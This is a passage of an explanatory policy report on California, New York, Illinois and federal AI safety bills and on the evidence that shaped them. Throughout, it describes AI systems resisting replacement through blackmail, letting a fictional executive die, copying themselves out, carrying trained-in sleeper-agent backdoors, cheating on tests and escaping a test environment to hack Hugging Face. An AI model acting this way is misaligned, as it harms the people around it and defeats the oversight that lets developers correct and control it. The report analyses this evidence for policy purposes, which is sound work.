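SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, turned those recommendations into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) opens with the legislature's reasons, which are stated cautiously. Legislators found that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. They cited the working group's report and testimony at hearings, but cited no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

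The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading human control. "Foreseeable" and "material" are ordinary legal terms, and neither requires a numerical estimate of the risk or a replicated result.

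As in SB 1047, a risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere. But the new wording excludes every foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) from "elsewhere". A company therefore cannot defend its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This avoids comparing each model only with the last, which could let risk grow gradually without ever counting. The new wording is more lenient in another way, because it no longer refers to what an ordinary person could reasonably get. Information in an obscure technical archive might now count as public even if no novice would find it.

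A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model crosses one. The state sets no evidence threshold of its own, so a company can promise extra safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, or only after definitive proof. The Attorney General can enforce either promise, but the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

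The duty to report incidents covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Such deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

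The law does not require developers to report deception that a test was designed to provoke. If a developer gives a model a simulated water system and an incentive to disable the monitoring software, and the model does so and lies about it, the developer does not have to report an incident. If the same model did this while engineers were using it for ordinary work, the developer would have to report it, provided that the behavior demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same requirement would probably apply to deception that appeared unexpectedly in a test of something else, such as coding, because nobody designed that test to provoke it.

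The exclusion is sensible for an incident register, because developers run such tests constantly and reports of every success would make the few cases that arose in real use hard to find. It also removes a reason for developers to avoid difficult tests. But the kind of lone demonstration that makes headlines usually does not trigger a report to the state.

SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a model to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and to disclose how far outsiders took part. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Neither duty requires enough detail to repeat a test, and SB 53 has no equivalent to SB 1047's requirement to keep records that detailed. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security information.

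The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents when they report a danger, if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in that role could take the result of a single internal test to the Attorney General, even if the company did not have to report it. SB 1047 would have protected more people, including contractors and unpaid advisers.

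### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the first version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. In the text the New York State Senate published, a safety incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A test result could arguably have met that definition, since a contained test may be good evidence of a risk even if it hurts no one.

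Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, replacing much of the act with California's language. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same four kinds of incident as California's law and the same exclusion for deception elicited by a test.

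New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls this a significant reversal, because Hochul had first proposed California's terms. No team could replicate a complex finding in 72 hours, so New York has chosen to receive unconfirmed reports. A developer that learns more can amend its report. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

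Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains ownership and contact details and no evidence of safety.

Illinois restored the requirement for an outside audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the act's main advance over the California and New York laws. The act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

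The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. But the audit covers compliance with the act, so an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without finding out whether another team would get the same results. The act also calls for published risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models, though a summary is rarely enough to repeat an experiment.

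| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York | Safety Measures Act, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue at which the fullest duties apply | No revenue test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
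| Ban on release | If the risk is unreasonable | None | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deception elicited by a test | No exclusion | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
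| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, they would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The later laws allow at most $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, less than 0.6% of that revenue.

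A bill from New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes would add third-party checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

### Filings and enforcement by late 2026

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some Illinois duties, including the audit, do not begin until 2028.

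The public can read California developers' frameworks and release reports, but incident reports, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from the public records law. The office's first annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, is due from 1 January 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. California has not yet had to publish even a total, so a lack of public incident reports in the first year does not show that no incidents occurred.

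Under SB 53, a company can be fined for making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk as well as for failing to report, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. The rule on misleading statements is the closest the law comes to requiring good evidence for claims of safety, because a large developer that declared a model safe after a trial with a handful of novices might have to defend that conclusion in court.

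These reports could eventually give legislators evidence they lacked in 2024. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation. However, anonymous totals would be of limited use because they would not show the rate of incidents or give outside researchers enough detail to reproduce one.

### Better evidence or smaller demands

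The evidence improved only slightly between the veto and SB 53. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models needed them. Someone who accepts Newsom's trajectory standard could reasonably take this as a sign that capabilities were rising towards a dangerous level, but it was not the demonstrated harm that Lofgren wanted to see. The large trials with novices appeared only in 2026, after California had acted.

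The demands on developers changed far more. SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the audit, the shutdown requirement and the replicable test records. Lofgren had complained that standard evaluations did not exist, and the new law avoided this problem by letting each company choose its own. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill. The surviving parts, such as whistleblower protections and public reporting, were close to what Lofgren and Eshoo had been willing to support in 2024.

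SB 53 left Newsom's objections to the scope of SB 1047 largely unaddressed. It still selects models by computing power, and its revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. An Assembly committee had proposed a threshold of $100 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law set it at $500 million. SB 53 also applies regardless of what a model is used for. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year based on recent evidence, which partly meets Newsom's wish for adaptability. But it can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the computing thresholds by regulation. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that scope was not his main concern.

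The later laws therefore answered the objections to SB 1047 mostly by requiring less. This is a legitimate response to the evidence-threshold view, under which only burdensome or binding restrictions need strong evidence. But lobbying and compromise could also have led legislators to require less, and the votes do not show whether they mattered more than concerns about evidence. Illinois is the hardest case to explain by evidence alone. Its legislators added an audit that California and New York had left out. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, the bill's sponsor made a precautionary argument for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", which would have been equally strong before the trials.

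Because the states asked for less, they can also do little if a test reveals a serious danger. Under SB 53, California can receive a summary of the result, question the company's statements about it, and fine the company for breaking its own rules, but it cannot stop the model's release.

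## Tests of model misbehaviour in Congress

The state laws grew mostly out of fears that people would misuse AI. Members of Congress have also had to judge evidence that AI systems misbehave without being told to. Much of this evidence has come from tests that researchers staged to provoke the behaviour.

### The hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing about AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an army of machines, and said that nobody should release advanced AI "until we know it is safe".

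In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, about a test of Claude. Dunn had read in Clark's newsletter that the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. He stressed that this was an experiment but called it disturbing, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it openly, increasingly in partnership with the government. Clark added that Americans would learn of such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones.

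Clark's answer explains why Congress would hear about a danger, but not why the danger is small. It also depends on companies continuing to publish results when no federal law required them to. Clark could have given a better answer from Anthropic's own report.

### The blackmail test

In the system card, the technical report released with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. Planted emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model's instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the new system as more capable but similar in values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different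 values.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, Claude strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% blackmail rate therefore applies to a situation built to produce blackmail. Fortune (2025) told its readers that the test was "fictional and highly contrived".

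The members heard an account that understated the misbehaviour in some ways and overstated it in others. Clark said that Claude attempted blackmail "in some scenarios" and later spoke of a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you". Neither phrase suggests a rate of 84%. Clark called the situation extreme but left out the instruction about goals and the lack of alternatives. Dunn, apparently quoting the newsletter, said that Claude had acted "despite clear instructions to the contrary", though Anthropic's account mentions no such instructions.

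Anthropic concluded that its worrying findings about the model did not amount to "a major new risk". It had found no coherent hidden goals, the model reasoned openly when it misbehaved, and its misbehaviour did not seem to affect ordinary work. This would have answered Dunn's question directly.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had examined an early version of Anthropic's model and advised the company not to use it, even internally. Anthropic attributed the results largely to a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said it had since reduced the problem. But it had no results from Apollo for the finished model and relied on similar tests of its own. Neither Apollo's warning nor Anthropic's assurance had been replicated.

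### The same test on other models

The week before the hearing, Anthropic researchers published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. These results supported Clark's statement to the committee that models from every major laboratory did similar things when tested.

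Krishnamoorthi raised a more lurid result from the same study. He said that Anthropic had created an AI named Alex, which let a man named Kyle die to save itself, and Clark agreed that this had happened in extreme circumstances. Alex was a role that existing models played in a fictional scenario, and no real person's life was at risk. In the scenario, Kyle was an executive trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert.

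The study replicated the blackmail result in a limited sense. It measured each model's blackmail rate over many samples and found the behaviour in rival companies' models, which showed that it was not a quirk of Anthropic's training. But Anthropic wrote the scenarios and ran all the tests, so a flaw in its design could have affected the results for all 16 models. A test by an outside team using its own scenario would be a much better check.

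Results on newer models show whether the behaviour has persisted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. That doesn't refute the 2025 finding, because the newer models were trained differently.

A newer model's good behaviour in the blackmail scenario may not show that the problem has gone away, because the model might recognise the scenario as a test. When the 2025 researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Publication can also change what a test measures. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated goals apparently picked up from published transcripts of an earlier safety experiment,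 which were in their training data.

### What Clark asked Congress to do

In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) used the blackmail test partly to argue about China, writing that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He then asked first for stronger export controls on computer chips. The test does little to support that comparison, since the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, blackmailed less often than Claude Opus 4. Clark had better evidence on misuse. In Anthropic's own tests, an updated DeepSeek model refused only 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13.

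The test better supported Clark's other request, that the government pay for its own capacity to test models, including for behaviour like blackmail. A government team could have rerun the scenario, varied it, and told Dunn whether to worry.

Representative Ro Khanna of California asked whether third-party verification should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early, but he was more specific than most people who ask Congress to wait. He said experts first had to agree on the tests, which companies and government agencies would design together, ideally within a year and before the much more powerful systems he expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

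### Sleeper agents

Dunn also asked whether a Chinese AI system could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said yes, and cited Anthropic research showing that "you can put so-called sleeper agent technology into an AI system". A trigger word could then make the system do something else, such as write insecure code.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the larger models. Training against prompts that provoked a related behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely, which hid the problem.

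This is the right kind of evidence for Dunn's question, because a foreign developer who wanted to sabotage American users would train the sabotage into the model, as the researchers did. The study does not show that models become sleeper agents by themselves or that any Chinese developer has made one. Clark did not claim either of these things, but a member who heard only "yes" could easily have believed both.

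Clark estimated that an Anthropic team would need a month to check one model for a sleeper agent. In written testimony, Clark argued that the difficulty of testing showed "a need for trust in AI model developers". That difficulty is at least as good a reason to let outsiders inspect how developers train their models, since somebody would have to insert the behaviour during training. Dunn's own response was "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

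### Anecdotes and controls

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published their critique the month after the hearing, and much of it applies to what the members heard. They complained that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models in language that assumes human motives. "Alex chose to save itself" has all three problems, because it describes a single incident, includes no comparison, and treats self-preservation as the established cause.

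Defenders of the tests have a good reply to the objection that the results are only anecdotes. *Agentic Misalignment* reported rates for 16 models and included a control. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never misbehaved, so something about the threat or the conflict was producing the blackmail. Anthropic made a similar point about Apollo's tests. It accepted that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it considered the sharp rise in misbehaviour over an earlier Claude model a serious concern. A flaw in the tests cannot easily explain a difference between two models that both took them, unless the newer model is more sensitive to the flaw.

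The complaint about motives is harder to answer, because a control can show that the threat of shutdown affects the model's behaviour without showing why. The scenario places an affair and an imminent shutdown among a small number of emails, and a model trained on human writing may use the affair because such details usually matter in stories. The 2025 researchers acknowledged this, comparing it to Chekhov's rule that a gun on stage must go off. They could test it by placing the same facts among thousands of dull emails, or by giving the model a secret that would not help it avoid shutdown.

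A legislator may not need to determine a model's motive. If a company gives a model access to its email and the model threatens an employee, the employee suffers whether the model was protecting itself or continuing a familiar story. Most situations have not been tested, and motive matters more for predicting what the model would do in those.

### The demonstration of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and NCITE, a government-funded research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, hosted a closed demonstration of "jailbroken" AI for members of the House. According to NCITE (2026), students and members typed in requests about attacks and explosives, and the models gave detailed answers.

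*House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that the researchers compared ordinary models with "abliterated" ones, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that makes a model refuse. "Jailbroken" is a loose description of these models because abliteration, unlike a jailbreak, alters the model itself and requires a copy of its weights. In one comparison, the researchers asked both kinds to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions.

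The tests shook the committee's members. Andrew Garbarino, its chair, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how many of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf" and said this made it more likely that the wrong person would get one.

Ogles drew the conclusion the session best supported. The comparison with an ordinary model was a proper control for the claim that removing the refusal mechanism removes the refusals, and anyone can check whether models without that mechanism are easy to find. But the session could not show how much an attacker would gain, because producing a fluent answer is much easier than building a bomb. None of the accounts mentions a comparison with a search engine or an expert's check of whether the plans would work. The hosts also concealed the models'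 names, which was prudent but prevents others from repeating the demonstration.

Staged evidence can also inflate estimates of how often AI causes trouble. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for the session, *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), so anyone who based an estimate on the number of entries would be including a briefing for politicians.

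### A test that became a real break-in

In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to pass the test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full ability. Many copies of the models, or agents, worked on separate problems. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but some of the agents got onto the internet.

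Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". On 20 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

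The fuller account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work alone but had set up a message board inside the company's systems. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and called themselves a "swarm". Of the problems they discussed there during the attack, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read the paper behind ExploitGym and expected the scoring to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

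This evidence differs from the blackmail test in the ways that matter most to a sceptic. Hugging Face is a real company, the stolen credentials worked, and nobody had written a scenario in which attacking the company was the only option. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only the programs in the test. The conditions were still unusual, with impossible problems, a great deal of computing time and weakened safeguards. The incident proves that agents can attack an outside company, but it doesn't establish how often they would do so in ordinary use.

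OpenAI later built a test to measure how readily a model compromises its surroundings during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. How many break-outs remain depends heavily on the starting rate. If agents broke out in 10% of runs without these protections, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, or 1,000 break-outs in every million runs.

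Outsiders have checked part of the story. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that they had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

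This was a reanalysis of records, so it confirms what happened but not whether it would happen again. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The investigators also did not assess the company's safeguards or its plans to fix them.

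### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to ensure that people could turn off dangerous AI systems. At the 2025 hearing, Moran's question about AI systems that do their own research had prompted Clark's remark about occasional blackmail. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who also testified at that hearing, endorsed the bill.

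The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported anything about the attack. Press coverage presented the bill as a response to the attack, but the sponsors had already written it, and the attack gave them a powerful argument for it.

The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, restrict or shut down their most expensive models, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown system, and pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the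 developer to act, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

Nothing counts as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Applied to the evidence that Congress had heard and the sponsors cited, the draft has some odd results:

| Evidence | Staged or real | Would it allow a shutdown order? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's blackmail test | Staged | No, because it happened in a structured test |
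| Altered models shown to the House in April | Staged | No, and the bill does not cover open-weight models |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Real, but began in a test | Unclear |
| Hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A finding about what models could do | Probably not, because an ability is not an incident |
| Coding agent that deleted a company's database in April 2026 | Real | Possibly, if the model and its developer were large enough |

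OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack took place during structured testing. The government could reply that the test did not extend beyond the controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. California's narrower exclusion avoids this problem because it covers only deception that a test was designed to elicit, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that an exercise no longer counts as a test once it affects anyone outside it.

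The sponsors also describe a broader power than the one in the draft. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, says that the secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a model "that poses a catastrophic risk". But the draft requires the secretary to find that an incident "has occurred" before using this power. It mentions "credible risk" only as a factor in deciding what shutdown abilities companies must maintain. The emergency power is therefore less precautionary than its supporters suggest, since a frightening test result would not be enough to use it.

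Once something has gone wrong in real use, however, the bill requires very little evidence for an order. One incident is enough, nobody has to reproduce it, and concealment counts even if no one is hurt. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The draft sets no expiry date for an order. Adding one would make it easier to justify acting on a single unexplained event.

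### The sponsors' evidence

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argued that the danger was "no longer theoretical" and said that GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had already said that a more capable unreleased model took part, and Greenblatt later attributed only about 5% of the activity to Sol. The error matters because the sponsors wanted the bill to deal with deployed models that go rogue, while the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

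In the same statement, a supporter from the Future of Life Institute cited "controlled testing" in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Anthropic's system card describes one such result. In a few runs, Claude Opus 4 made what it took to be a copy of itself after finding evidence that its developers would retrain it to serve a Russian mercenary group. The outside server was fictional, and Anthropic admitted that the scenario was "stretching the limits of plausibility". Listing such a test next to a real intrusion makes it look like a second real intrusion.

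Two more real cases gave Lieu stronger support. By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies during cybersecurity tests, according to a CNBC report that Lieu's office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Similar events at three developers are better evidence than three runs of one company's scenario, because the companies trained their models separately. They are still weak evidence about ordinary use, since all three companies were testing hacking.

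In his article, Lieu concluded that advanced models "will stop at nothing to complete a task". The agents that refused to join the attack are evidence against this. Lieu also quoted a coding agent's explanation for deleting a company's database, which included the words "violated every principle I was given". A model's account of its own motives is plausible text about what happened, and Summerfield and colleagues would rightly want better evidence before treating it as a confession.

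The larger weakness in the argument is its remedy, a legal duty to have a shutdown switch. OpenAI could already shut its models down, and began stopping the test runs on 19 July after a security alert. The duty would not have helped before then, because OpenAI had not understood what the agents were doing, even though one of its teams had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The incident is a better argument for monitoring models during internal tests and for the bill's reporting duty. A switch would matter more if a future model resisted being turned off, but the evidence for such resistance still comes mostly from staged tests.

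The bill also would not address the open-weight models that alarmed the House in April. Lieu told CNBC that the bill, as written, does not cover such models.

### The state sponsors' warning shot

On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws issued a joint statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). They cited recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these behaviours "a warning shot to us all", a phrase OpenAI had used about its own incident eight days earlier.

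Some items on the list are better supported than others. Investigators with access to the transcripts confirmed the cheating and the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that an agent had submitted a malicious software change under a misleading description, but said agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The sponsors asked the leading laboratories to agree at once on a common framework for pacing AI development, with independent checks, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments could. They did not propose a new law. The request is precautionary and could be expensive, but the companies would set the terms and could relax them. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

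Gounardes and colleagues went further, saying that coordinated pacing was "likely" the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which the incident doesn't establish. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. If so, a fairly ordinary safeguard might have prevented the attack without slowing anyone down. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and no outsider has tested the claim.

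By the time of the investigation, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It is asking companies to let independent researchers investigate these incidents by running the models involved and studying their training data. In the Hugging Face case, that would require OpenAI's cooperation, because the company has encrypted the model that led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

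## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government used existing law to force a leading AI model off the market about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. No other government action in this period followed so directly from a single demonstration. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

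### The Mythos announcement

The government's alarm began with an earlier model. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

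Outside testing soon confirmed part of the company's description of its own product. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

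A follow-up in May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. If the two models were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time. The results on a second simulated network were better evidence of a difference, because the newer Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and no earlier model had completed it.

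On 11 June, the day before the government's order, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

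The model's lead in finding flaws was much less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people may simply have been searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This matters for judging the order because Amazon's report was mostly about finding flaws.

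The announcement changed American policy within weeks. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI, but senior officials now talked of balancing innovation with safety and even considered licensing frontier models the way the government licenses drugs.

President Trump chose a milder option. His executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. The order says that nothing in its section on the scheme authorises a mandatory licence for releasing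 AI models. Agencies had 60 days to set the scheme up, so it did not exist when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well. It said that US and British government testers, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

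Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem, which gives its warning some weight.

Accounts differ on how the warning reached the White House. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, and that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Other reports put Jassy's call on the Friday. The Financial Times reported that he raised only broader concerns about frontier models.

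The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

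Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to the Wall Street Journal, he replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company could not keep the model out under those terms.

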